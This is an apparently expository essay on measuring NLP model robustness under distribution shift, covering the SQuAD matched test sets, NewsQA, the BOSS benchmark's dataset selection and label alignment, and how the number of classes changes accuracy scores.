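On new Wikipedia text, 95% of the models scored within 2.7 points of their original result. If repeating the procedure lowers scores by about 1.5 points whatever the source, the change of source lowers them by roughly another 2 points on the New York Times, 12.5 on Reddit and 16 on Amazon.

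The smallest drop, on the new Wikipedia test set, is the least certain. Miller and colleagues give confidence intervals of about ±0.6 points for the scores on this set, but its questions come from only 48 articles, with about 165 questions per article. A few unusually hard articles could move the average by more than 0.6 points. This is much less of a concern for the Reddit and Amazon results, because those drops are much larger and come from almost 2,000 documents each.

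Models that did better on SQuAD usually did better on the new sets too. They also lost fewer points on Amazon reviews, but this is mostly the ceiling effect that appeared with CIFAR-10. BiDAF, an older model, fell from 77.2 to 56.2, while XLNet-123 fell from 94.9 to 85.7. On the probit scale the two drops are 0.59 and 0.57, so by this measure better models were about as sensitive to the change.

Testing a single model can mislead. XLNet, which had the highest SQuAD score, lost 10.7 F1 points and about 40 exact-match points on the New York Times test set. It probably found roughly the right answer but got its start or end wrong. Converting unusual characters and punctuation to plain ones didn't remove the drop, and Miller and colleagues give no other explanation. Anyone who had tested only XLNet would have concluded that newspaper text is a serious problem for these models.

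### What the human scores rule out

Models would also lose points if the new questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, but then people should do worse too. To check this, three of the paper's authors practised on 500 training questions with feedback, then answered about 1,000 questions from each of the four new sets and from SQuAD's development set. They averaged 95.1 on the original questions and at least 92 on every new set.

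On Amazon, people lost 3.0 points and the models lost an average of 17.4. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because the people started near the ceiling. XLNet-123 is a fairer comparison because it started at 94.9. It lost 9.2 points, about three times as many as the people did.

People also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, although its source hadn't changed, so most of their loss on Reddit and Amazon probably comes from repeating the procedure. The human average was only 0.3 points lower on Amazon than on new Wikipedia, well within the margin of error, while XLNet-123 scored 6.5 points lower. This is good evidence that the Amazon questions are answerable and that their reference answers are about as reliable as the new Wikipedia ones.

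The human baseline is weaker evidence that the questions are equally hard for a machine. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that their early model did worse when a question's grammar differed more from that of the sentence containing the answer, while human scores stayed level. A test set with more of these questions would lower such a model's scores but not people's. People have also read plenty of informal writing, whereas most of these models learned the question-answering task from Wikipedia paragraphs alone. The human baseline can therefore rule out defective questions as the main cause of a drop, but not a change in the mix of questions.

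### The comparison with NewsQA

Testing SQuAD models on news would take less work with NewsQA, an existing set of questions about CNN articles. Miller and colleagues object to such comparisons because too much changes at once, including how well people score. In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) had the same four people answer 1,000 questions from each dataset and measured a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD and 69.4 on NewsQA.

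The way the questions were written is a likely reason. NewsQA's question writers saw only an article's headline and summary points, because its creators wanted questions that didn't simply reword a sentence in the text. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full article, which didn't always contain them. When NewsQA's creators classified 1,000 questions from each dataset, 33.9% of those in NewsQA required inference or combining several sentences, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD.

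Full CNN articles are also much longer than SQuAD paragraphs, and Trischler and colleagues checked whether length explained the difference. They used a simple method that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question. It found the answer sentence 79.4% of the time on SQuAD and 35.4% on NewsQA. They then joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs into passages at least as long as the news articles. Accuracy fell but stayed well above the NewsQA figure, so length explains only part of the gap for this method.

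NewsQA is hard even for a model trained on it. One model in the NewsQA paper scored 70.9 on SQuAD's development set when trained on SQuAD, and 49.6 on NewsQA's when trained on NewsQA. A drop of that size for a SQuAD model tested on NewsQA would therefore be weak evidence about its robustness.

Like NewsQA, the New York Times set moves from an encyclopedia to news, but it keeps SQuAD's procedure and passage lengths. The average model lost only 3.8 points on it, and people lost almost nothing. This suggests that much of the difficulty of moving from SQuAD to NewsQA has little to do with news writing, although the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of procedure because NewsQA uses articles from CNN.

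### Whether only the source text changed

Miller and colleagues attribute the drops purely to changes in the source text, not to differences in annotation. That reasonably describes what they changed, but a worker who reads a saucepan review will ask different questions from one who reads about the European Parliament. The same instructions can therefore produce a different mix of questions and answers, and the paper's appendices show that they did.

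New York Times answers include more names of people, and Amazon answers include more adjective phrases. The team also hand-labelled 192 questions from each set by the reasoning they required. Questions that required world knowledge to connect different words made up 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. Questions that required combining several sentences made up 8.9% of the SQuAD sample and 16.7% of both the New York Times and Amazon samples.

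To estimate the effect of a changed mix, the team used a simple prediction. Let F<sub>k</sub> be a model's F1 on questions of type k in SQuAD, and let q<sub>k</sub> be the share of that type in the new set. The predicted score is

q₁F₁ + q₂F₂ + … + qₙFₙ

In the paper's invented example, a model scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places. Moving from an even mix to one with 30% noun phrases and 70% places would lower its average from 87.5 to 82.5. Any larger drop needs another explanation.

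For Reddit, the changed mix of answer types predicts a loss of 2 to 3 points. A similar calculation for the difference in grammar between question and answer sentence predicts a loss of 1.9 points. Even if these losses don't overlap, they leave about 9 points of the 14-point loss unexplained. The changed mix of reasoning types predicts almost no loss on any of the new sets.

The last of these checks is rough because each model's SQuAD score on world-knowledge questions is based on only 16 of the 192 questions (8.3%). All of the predictions also assume that a question type is as hard in the new text as in the old. If adjective answers are harder to find in reviews than in encyclopedia articles, the method counts the added difficulty as part of the unexplained remainder.

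Errors by the crowdworkers can't explain the Amazon drop. When the team removed malformed questions and wrong answers by hand, scores rose by an average of 0.86 points on new Wikipedia and fell by 0.09 on Amazon. Matching passages by character count still left slightly more words per passage on Reddit and Amazon, and somewhat more passages with many sentences in the three non-Wikipedia sets, but predictions based on these differences didn't account for the drops either.

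The remaining drop could come from unfamiliar vocabulary, informal grammar, first-person narration or something that nobody measured. The passages also still differ in form, since a Wikipedia passage is one paragraph of a longer article and a Reddit passage is a whole post with its title attached. The experiment shows that changing the source causes a large drop under a fixed procedure, but not which property of the source is responsible.

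### Long reviews may not be typical reviews

Matching by length also affects which reviews enter the test set. Much of the original SQuAD collection excludes paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, or about 80 words, so most of the matched Amazon passages must be at least that long. A short review, such as one mentioning only that a kettle works well and arrived on time, has almost no chance of being included.

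Miller and colleagues don't report the usual length of the reviews, but one as long as an encyclopedia paragraph is probably unusual. Its writer may be unusually angry or thorough, or may be comparing several products. A later filter is also more likely to remove short reviews, because it drops documents that average fewer than two usable questions per paragraph.

The average drop of 17.4 points therefore applies to long home and kitchen reviews that gave workers enough to ask about. The drop on typical reviews could be smaller, because a short text has fewer wrong spans to choose from, or larger, because it has less context.

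Merging the newspaper paragraphs largely avoided this problem by letting ordinary short paragraphs into the sample. However, some passages now join paragraphs that the journalist had separated. Merging unrelated reviews would make less sense, since two customers' opinions don't form one text.

Controlling length is still useful because, without matching, a SQuAD model's result on Amazon could have mixed an effect of length with the effect of the writing. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained sentiment models on single sentences and tested them on film reviews several sentences long. Larger models did better on the sentences but no better on the reviews, which made them look less robust. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with inputs longer than those in training.

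### Later results on the same test sets

Training on more varied questions helped at least one model. Miller and colleagues tested five models from a competition whose entrants trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of them, Delphi, dropped 6.7 points to 88.0 on Reddit, where the best model trained only on SQuAD scored 85.4. But many of the models with extra training data were little or no more robust than the SQuAD models.

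Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including these four. On the new Wikipedia set, all the models again scored close to their SQuAD results. Language models that answered from a prompt, with a few worked examples or none, were the most robust on average across the 15 datasets. For a given SQuAD score, they did better on the other datasets than models trained further on SQuAD. The best model with full SQuAD training beat the best prompted model by over 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

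Size seems to matter less. Awadalla and colleagues found no strong link between robustness and the number of parameters in two families of models trained on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues compared five sizes of one model, and versions of another pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of general text. Among models with equal SQuAD scores, neither model size nor the amount of pretraining text made much difference to average robustness in question answering.

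Both studies mostly report averages that combine the matched sets with unmatched ones. Awadalla and colleagues' 15 datasets include English exams from China and trivia questions paired with web search results, which differ from SQuAD in how people wrote the questions as well as in the text. An advantage for prompted models could therefore come from handling new kinds of question, new kinds of text or both. Separate results for the four matched sets would help distinguish these explanations, because only those sets follow almost the same procedure as SQuAD.

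## The BOSS benchmark and the case for the hardest datasets

For their benchmark, BOSS (Benchmark suite for Out-of-distribution robustneSS), Yuan and colleagues looked for datasets on which trained models do badly. They considered Miller and colleagues' matched test sets but rejected them as too easy. A model Yuan and colleagues trained on SQuAD scored 93.1 F1 on SQuAD and 89.0 on the matched sets, a drop of only about 4 points. BOSS covers five language tasks, each with one training set and three shifted test sets.

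### The complaint about SST and IMDb

Yuan and colleagues begin their case for BOSS with the datasets that earlier researchers chose. In sentiment analysis, a common test was to train a classifier on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and try it on IMDb, a set of long film reviews from the IMDb website, or the other way round. Most of the nine sentiment studies they surveyed used both datasets. They consider the pair too similar to test robustness, because both consist of film reviews. When performance drops only slightly from one dataset to the other, there is also little room to see whether a new training method helps.

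In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained ten classifiers on each of these datasets and tested them on the other, with every review labelled positive or negative. RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text, lost 3.4 points when trained on IMDb and tested on SST, and 2.8 points in the other direction. These small drops fit the complaint, but the seven older classifiers in the same experiment lost between 6 and 26 points from IMDb to SST, and one of them fell from 89.9% to 63.7%.

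SST and IMDb differ enough to cause large failures in older classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the SST texts as pithy reviews by experts and the IMDb texts as full-length reviews by ordinary people. A small drop in performance can mean that the data barely changed or that the model is robust to the change. The older classifiers' failures suggest that RoBERTa's small drop reflects robustness.

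### How Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets

The selection procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a training set that is large and varied enough to teach the task. For sentiment, this was a collection of Amazon reviews covering 29 kinds of product.
2. Look for test sets from other sources. Candidates drop out if they share a source with the training set or with another test set, or if their texts are too similar in meaning to the training texts.
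3. Train a reference model on the training set, test it on the remaining candidates and keep the ones with the largest drops.

To measure similarity, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, an embedding model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The average of all the vectors in a dataset is its centroid, c. The similarity of datasets A and B is the cosine of the angle between their centroids, multiplied by 100:

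similarity(A, B) = 100 × (c<sub>A</sub> · c<sub>B</sub>) / (|c<sub>A</sub>| |c<sub>B</sub>|)

Question answering is a good example of how the steps interact. SQuAD is the training set, and Yuan and colleagues call Miller and colleagues' sets "SQuAD Shifts".

| Candidate | Similarity to SQuAD | Average passage length | F1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD Shifts | 42.8 | 139 | 89.0 | Rejected, drop too small |
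| HotpotQA | 73.0 | 193 | 74.1 | Rejected, also from Wikipedia |
| Trivia-QA | 75.7 | 673 | 73.2 | Rejected, also from Wikipedia |
| NaturalQuestions | 73.5 | 159 | 64.5 | Rejected, too similar |
| NewsQA | 52.0 | 493 | 63.8 | Kept |
| AdvQA | 96.3 | 115 | 51.2 | Kept |
| SearchQA | 69.2 | 643 | 37.5 | Kept |

Similarity alone would have made SQuAD Shifts the best choice and AdvQA the worst. AdvQA consists of questions that people wrote about SQuAD passages to fool question-answering models. Yuan and colleagues kept it because its builders had deliberately started from SQuAD to expose weaknesses in models trained on SQuAD. They made similar exceptions for AdvCivil, a set of doctored online comments (similarity 95.2 to its training set), and WANLI, a set of sentence pairs (85.2).

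*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes BOSS as using SimCSE distances to build maximally challenging splits, but the reference model's scores seem to have mattered more than the distances. In four of the five tasks, the three chosen datasets are the three candidates on which the model scored lowest. In the fifth task, finding names in text, Yuan and colleagues passed over a low-scoring dataset because it came from Wikipedia, like the training data.

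For question answering, the centroid similarity score also doesn't reflect how people wrote the questions, because Yuan and colleagues compared only the passages. NewsQA is harder than SQuAD even for people, probably because its questions were produced differently. That difference may also explain some of the model's 29-point drop on NewsQA.

### Sentiment scores beside class count and length

For sentiment analysis, Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large, a Google language model, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on all seven candidate datasets. These are the results in the first version of their paper, from June 2023, set beside two structural features:

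| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average length in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | Product reviews | 3 | 71.5 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Amazon product reviews | 2 | 130.1 | 95.6% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 228.5 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 3 | 131.6 | 89.3% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 18.8 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 19.6 | 49.9% |
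| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 3 | 13.8 | 47.4% |

(The paper later gives identical scores for the smaller T5-base, so one of the two names is probably a slip.)

BOSS includes the bottom three datasets. The model beats its in-distribution score only on the two datasets with two classes, and fewer classes usually mean higher scores. It scores lowest on the three datasets whose texts average under 20 words. Someone who saw only the last three columns might conclude that the model does poorly on short texts and the neutral class, and that the source of the text hardly matters.

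Accuracy is 17.5 points higher on IMDb than on SST. Both contain film reviews and the model was trained on neither, so the subject can't explain the difference. It could come from the length of the reviews, the neutral class, whether ordinary viewers or experts wrote them, or the labelling.

Of the datasets in the table, Yelp comes closest to being structurally matched to Amazon. The two have the same three classes and long texts, though Yelp's are nearly twice as long on average. The model lost less than 2 points on Yelp, which is not in BOSS.

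These results don't show that length or class count caused the drops. The short datasets also come from different sources, and one of them, DynaSent, is adversarial, designed around the failures of earlier sentiment models. With only seven datasets, several explanations fit equally well. Cutting the Amazon test reviews to 20 words, or removing the neutral sentences from SST, would help separate these explanations.

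### How the labels were aligned

Another possible explanation, based on the paper's appendix, is that the datasets' classes were constructed differently. Yuan and colleagues reduced the five-star ratings in Amazon and Yelp to three classes by keeping reviews with one, three or five stars and discarding those with two or four. For SST, whose sentences have sentiment scores from 0 to 1, they divided the range into five equal bins and discarded the second and fourth. DSC and IMDb kept their original two classes, while SemEval and DynaSent kept their original three. For most of the datasets, they also matched class balance by cutting every class to the size of the smallest.

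Discarding the intermediate ratings removes mild opinions from the training data. A tweet that calls a phone "pretty good" may count as positive in SemEval, but the model was not trained on the four-star reviews that most resemble it. The model learned to separate strong praise, strong complaints and a middle class, so it could easily put mild praise in the middle.

"Neutral" may also mean different things for reviews and tweets. A three-star review often weighs good points against bad ones, while a neutral tweet may contain no opinion. This difference would be concept shift, and it would lower the score even if the model interpreted the text of every tweet correctly.

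Among the three-class datasets, this explanation fits the scores better than length does. Accuracy is 75% or more on the datasets without mild opinions and below 50% on the two that include them. Length can't explain why accuracy is 25 points higher on SST than on SemEval, since their texts are about equally long. But tweets and adversarial sentences differ from film reviews in other ways too, so labelling is only one more confound.

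### Choosing test data by one model's failures

A dataset on which one model fails may be hard for every model, or it may happen to hit that model's particular weaknesses. It may also contain many wrong labels. For example, consider a model that answers correctly 80% of the time on each of two datasets with two classes, where 2% of the labels are wrong in the first dataset and 12% in the second. When a label is wrong, the model gets credit only if its answer is wrong too. Its measured accuracy is therefore 78.8% on the first dataset and 72.8% on the second, and a tester who chooses the dataset with the larger drop in accuracy will choose the one with more wrong labels.

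Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a more extreme version, in which the tester uses a model's failures to choose single examples. They took four datasets and 18 language models, and let each model in turn act as the adversary. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, works as follows:

1. Partly train the adversary on the task and record its internal representation of each example.
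2. Train many simple classifiers on those representations, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Discard the test examples that nearly all of these classifiers get right.
4. Repeat with what is left until few examples drop out.

Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder test sets. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, while random guessing gets about 33%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and a model did especially badly when it shared its pretrained base with the adversary. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so which model looked best depended largely on the most contentious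 labels.

BOSS is much less exposed to these problems because Yuan and colleagues chose among a handful of whole datasets, not thousands of examples. The sentiment sets are also hard for models outside the T5 family, which Yuan and colleagues used to choose the data. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an older language model, on the same Amazon reviews. It averaged 52.1% on the three shifted sets, while their own T5-large averaged 58.1%.

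Some of the individual datasets raise the fairness problem, though. AdvQA, DynaSent and ANLI (a set of sentence pairs like MNLI's) all came from efforts to find examples that particular models got wrong. Newer models that tend to make the same kinds of mistakes as those models will probably do worse on these datasets than equally good models that tend to make different ones.

### Easy datasets stop separating models

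The best reply to these objections is that an easy test eventually becomes useless. Yuan and colleagues make this argument against *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark whose datasets, they say, were chosen mainly for their popularity. For sentiment, *GLUE-X* trained models on a two-class version of SST and tested them on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. Every test set had to have the same labels as the training set, so a difference in the number of classes can't explain the results.

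The best model averaged 94.7% on the shifted reviews, compared with 92.4% for human annotators, and the six best models were within 1.6 points of each other. With millions of test reviews, even a small difference between two models can be real. But a much better model could score only slightly higher, and some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) similarly argues that more work on some popular data splits is unlikely to improve our understanding of robustness.

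A test can also be so hard that it fails to separate models. After Phang and colleagues filtered MNLI with strong adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, where a few lucky answers can change the ranking. ANLI, one of the chosen BOSS datasets, has the same problem, since the reference model scored 36.2% on it, barely above guessing.

A hard test set can also be structurally matched. Scores dropped sharply on Miller and colleagues' Reddit and Amazon sets, even though passage lengths were matched. Yuan and colleagues reported a single score for SQuAD Shifts. Its 29,753 questions equal the combined total of the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets, so the easy newspaper questions probably raised the average. Scoring each set separately might have given them a matched set that was also hard.

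### Three relations between in-distribution and shifted scores

On the rebuilt image test sets, a classifier's new score was a straight-line function of its old one. Yuan and colleagues looked for the same relation in BOSS. They produced models of varying quality by changing the size of the model, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of parameters that training could adjust. They then plotted each model's in-distribution score against its shifted score and found three patterns:

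- **A straight line.** Shifted scores rise steadily with in-distribution scores. This holds for sentiment, for finding names and for most of the toxic-comment data. The slope is below 1, so the drop grows as models improve.
- **A bent line.** In question answering, shifted scores rise slowly at first. After a turning point, a small gain on SQuAD brings a large gain on the shifted sets.
- **A V.** On sentence-pair tasks such as MNLI, shifted scores first fall as in-distribution scores rise, and then recover.

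Yuan and colleagues suggest that models start by learning shortcuts. In MNLI, a model can get many answers right by checking whether the two sentences share words. Learning this shortcut raises its MNLI score but lowers its score on data where the shortcut gives wrong answers. The lowered score recovers only later, when the model has learned enough about the actual task.

The V is more convincing on ContractNLI than on ANLI. On ANLI, every score lies between roughly 28% and 38%, close to guessing, so the V is only a few points deep. ANLI's builders also collected examples that earlier models had got wrong, so a half-trained model may simply be learning to make the same mistakes. But the V also appears on ContractNLI, a dataset of legal contracts, where the scores cover a much wider range. Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, which makes the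 exact shapes less certain.

One dataset, AdvCivil, fits none of the patterns. It consists of online comments with added typos and distracting sentences, and models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on it.

These shapes matter to anyone who tests only two or three models. On the left side of a V, the better in-distribution model looks less robust, and on the right side it looks more robust. For sentiment, the plots contain two straight lines instead of one, a shallow line for the smallest T5 and a steeper line for the larger versions that starts at about 85% in-distribution accuracy.

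### Language models without the Amazon training

Yuan and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on the sentiment task, prompting them with only an instruction and the list of possible labels. The table compares three of these models with two versions of T5 trained on the Amazon reviews.

| Model | Amazon | SST | SemEval | DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, reference model | 90.9% | 75.2% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
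| T5-3B, a larger version | 90.6% | 74.1% | 50.9% | 51.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, instruction only | 75.7% | 46.4% | 37.6% | 54.1% |
| text-davinci-003, instruction only | 82.9% | 77.1% | 66.9% | 70.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, instruction only | 85.6% | 77.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so their scores are better evidence about the datasets than about what language models can do now. Without any training on Amazon reviews, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 5 points lower than the reference model on Amazon but 18 points higher on SemEval and 27 points higher on DynaSent. Wrong labels and short texts therefore can't explain why T5 scored below 50%. A larger T5 with the same training did little better. The most likely cause is what the models learned from the Amazon reviews, perhaps including what counts as "neutral".

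Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in that conclusion. The language models may have seen these public datasets during pretraining, which would inflate their scores. The order of difficulty also depends on the model. DynaSent was the hardest set for the reference model, while SemEval was the hardest for gpt-3.5-turbo, so a tester who selected datasets based on gpt-3.5-turbo's failures could have built a different benchmark.

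### Later uses of the hard sentiment sets

O'Brien and colleagues used the BOSS sentiment and toxicity data to test a way of making classifiers more robust. They say they did not investigate what makes the datasets hard, and they accept that some examples might be difficult even by in-distribution standards. Their method still partly tests whether unfamiliar style is the cause. They had a language model rewrite each shifted text in the style of Amazon reviews, then combined the classifier's predictions for the original and the rewrites. If style were the main problem, this should have recovered much of the drop. BERT's average rose only from 52.1% to 57.2%, still 33 points below its Amazon score, and T5's rose by less than 2 points. However, the rewriting model was weak and may have lost some of the sentiment.

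In the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues tested a much better controlled shift. They rewrote a test set of news articles as social media posts and kept each article's topic label. The classes stayed the same, as did the underlying stories, as far as the rewriting was faithful. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.6%, a drop of about 6 points, compared with 38 points on the BOSS sentiment sets. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because a news topic is easier to recognise than a mild opinion, but the smaller drop has far fewer possible causes.

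More recent studies still use similar data, but they control for differences between datasets to varying degrees. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) pairs film reviews with SemEval tweets and notes that the two differ in topic, style and length at once. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) trains on SST and tests on tweets, product reviews, Yelp reviews and financial news, all with two classes. A neutral class therefore can't explain any drop in performance, but the texts still range in length from single posts to full reviews.

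## How the number of classes changes a score

In the BOSS sentiment data, the number of classes changed along with the source, length and labelling of the texts, so its effect was impossible to isolate. But accuracy usually falls as classes are added, even when nothing else changes, because each new class adds another plausible wrong answer. How far it falls depends on both the classifier and the number of classes.

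### Accuracy as an average of powers

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016), in *How many faces can be recognized?*, derived a formula for this effect. It covers classifiers that give every class a score and choose the class with the highest one. For a given input, let U be the probability that the correct class outscores a randomly drawn wrong class. With k classes there are k − 1 wrong ones, and the classifier is right only if the correct class outscores them all. If the wrong classes are independent draws, the probability of this is U multiplied by itself k − 1 times. Averaging over all inputs gives

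expected accuracy with k classes = E[U<sup>k − 1</sup>]

where E stands for the average. U is never above 1, so accuracy falls with each added class unless U is 0 or 1 for every input.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The classes are independent random draws from one large population, such as people whose faces a system might have to recognise.
- The score for one class doesn't depend on which other classes are on the list. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2018), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, call this a marginal classifier. One example is a system that compares a new photo with a stored photo of each person. Logistic regression and ordinary neural networks don't qualify, because they learn all their classes together.
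- Two classes never tie.
- Every class supplies the same share of the test inputs.

Sentiment labels break the first assumption because "neutral" isn't a random draw from a population of labels. It lies between "positive" and "negative", so a classifier can easily confuse it with either. We therefore can't use the formula to predict how many points a score should drop when a neutral class is added.

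### The same two-class score with different ten-class scores

Here are three invented classifiers that all score 95% with two classes:

| Values of U | 2 classes | 3 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every input | 95% | 90.3% | 63.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 for half the inputs, 0.9 for the other half | 95% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 for 95% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

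With ten classes, the first classifier has to score the right answer above nine wrong ones on every input, so its accuracy is 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 63%. The second is always right on half of its inputs and has an accuracy of 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%, on the other half, so its average accuracy is 69%. The third classifier's errors don't depend on the number of classes.

Two-class accuracy is the average of U, while ten-class accuracy is the average of U⁹, which also depends on how much U varies between inputs. A ten-class score therefore can't be predicted from a two-class score alone. Under the formula, a classifier that scores 95% with two classes could score anywhere from 63% to 95% with ten. With three classes, the range is only 90.3% to 95%, so adding a randomly drawn third class lowers such a classifier's score by at most about 5 points.

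### From 20 to 400 Telugu characters

Telugu, a language of southern India, has about 460 written symbols in common use. Achanta and Hastie (2015), in *Telugu OCR Framework using Deep Learning*, made a dataset of printed characters by rendering these symbols in 50 fonts and four styles. Zheng and colleagues used this dataset to compare accuracy on 20 and on 400 of the characters. In their 2018 paper, they also predicted the 400-class accuracy of three classifiers from smaller sets of characters by estimating how U varies and applying the formula.

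| Classifier | 20 classes | 400 classes | 400 classes, predicted from 20 | 400 classes, predicted from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 99.5% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.4% | 59.1% | | |
| Naive Bayes | 94.7% | 60.1% | | |
| Logistic regression | 92.2% | 71.1% | 88.2% | 72.1% |
| Support-vector machine | 86.0% | 54.5% | 67.3% | 59.7% |

The number of classes changed the ranking of the classifiers as well as their scores. Naive Bayes was 2.5 points ahead of logistic regression with 20 characters and 11 points behind with 400. The deep network's score fell by less than a point. Zheng and colleagues expect classifiers that learn their own features to learn better ones as classes are added. This would shift scores in the classifiers' favour, contrary to the assumption that scores stay fixed.

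Predictions from 20 classes were poor, off by 17 points for logistic regression and 13 for the support-vector machine. Predictions from 100 classes were off by 1 and 5 points. None of the three classifiers is marginal. The experiment also used only one random selection of 20 characters and one of 100, so some of the error may be due to chance.

*Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) introduces a later method, CleaneX, which trains a small neural network to estimate U for each input from the scores of the correct and wrong classes. Training adjusts these estimates until the formula reproduces the accuracies measured on the available classes. In simulations extrapolating from 100 or 500 classes to 2,000, the median error was below 5 points in almost every setting.

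Slavutsky and Benjamini didn't test CleaneX on the Telugu characters. On real data, its average error was lower than the 2018 method's by 18% for object photos (from 10 classes to 100), 32% for faces (from 200 to 1,672) and 22% for brain scans (from 200 to 1,000). On the faces, an older method that smooths the scores had an error 38% lower than CleaneX's. Slavutsky and Benjamini say the choice of starting classes is a considerable source of error. If those classes are unusually easy, it is hard to tell from the measured accuracies.

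A marginal classifier's score for fewer classes doesn't need extrapolation. Suppose a test has K classes and the correct one outscores R of the K − 1 wrong ones. The share of shorter lists, with k classes, on which the classifier would get this input right is

C(R, k − 1) / C(K − 1, k − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. If the correct class comes second out of ten, R is 8. The classifier would be right on 8/9 of the two-class lists and 28/36, or 78%, of the three-class lists. Averaging this share over all inputs brings a ten-class in-distribution score down to the class count of a smaller shifted set. However, it gives the score for an average list of classes, and the shifted set has one particular list.

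### Correcting for chance

A simpler remedy is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The 1/K also follows from the formula for U. When a classifier guesses, the correct class has no advantage, so U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of U<sup>K − 1</sup> is therefore 1/K.

The correction is exact for a classifier that, on each item, either reliably gives the right answer or picks a class at random. If it reliably gets 90% of the items right and picks at random on the rest, it scores 95% with two classes and 91% with ten, and both scores become 0.90 after correction. But most errors don't come from random picks. The first classifier in the invented table gets a corrected score of 0.90 with two classes and 0.59 with ten, and the second gets 0.90 and 0.66. A tester who compared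 either classifier's two scores would see a large drop even though the data hadn't shifted.

Correcting for lucky guesses barely changes a score when there are many classes, because such guesses are rare. Logistic regression falls 21 points on the Telugu characters both before and after the correction.

K also has to be the number of labels that the classifier can choose, which may differ from the number in the test set. The reference model's accuracy on the two-class IMDb reviews is 92.7%, which becomes 0.85 if it had two options and 0.89 if it could also answer "neutral". Its corrected score on its own three-class test is 0.86, so the choice of K determines whether it appears to do worse or better on IMDb. Unequal classes can also inflate the corrected score. If 90% of a two-class test set is positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" gets 0.80. If a test offers only one class,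 K is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

### Equal counts with unequal difficulty

Choosing shifted data with the same number of classes avoids these calculations and makes comparisons between models more reliable. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) tested 500 network designs on versions of ImageNet with randomly chosen classes removed, and found that the number of classes significantly affected how the designs compared.

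Two sets of five classes can still differ widely in difficulty. Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon (2020), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier*, created 10,000 five-class tasks from one collection of photos. For each task, they drew five of 20 classes at random and trained a simple classifier on five labelled photos per class, using features from a network trained on 64 other classes. Accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 98%, although the source, image size and class balance were the same for every task.

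Bontonou and colleagues varied one choice at a time. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points when they changed the classes and 2.0 points when they changed only the photos. The mammals, for instance, were hard to tell apart, so a task with several of them was harder than one with a single mammal and four objects. The variation may be smaller for classifiers with more than five examples per class, but similar classes remain harder to separate however many classes there are.

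Even with the same number of classes as the in-distribution set, a shifted set may produce lower scores simply because its classes resemble each other more. The two sets may also differ in how common each class is or where annotators drew the line between two labels.

### Restricting both tests to shared labels

If two datasets share some labels, a tester can compare scores on only those classes. This controls for more than matching the number of classes does, because both datasets then test the same choice, such as cat or dog.

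The tester has to restrict the labels the classifier can choose as well as the test inputs. In *Few-Class Arena*, Cao, Jain and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on random subsets of ImageNet with 2 to 1,000 classes. Networks trained and tested on the same subset became more accurate as the number of classes fell. Networks trained on all 1,000 classes became less accurate when the test images came from only a few of them. Their accuracy probably failed to rise because they could still answer with any of the 1,000 labels.

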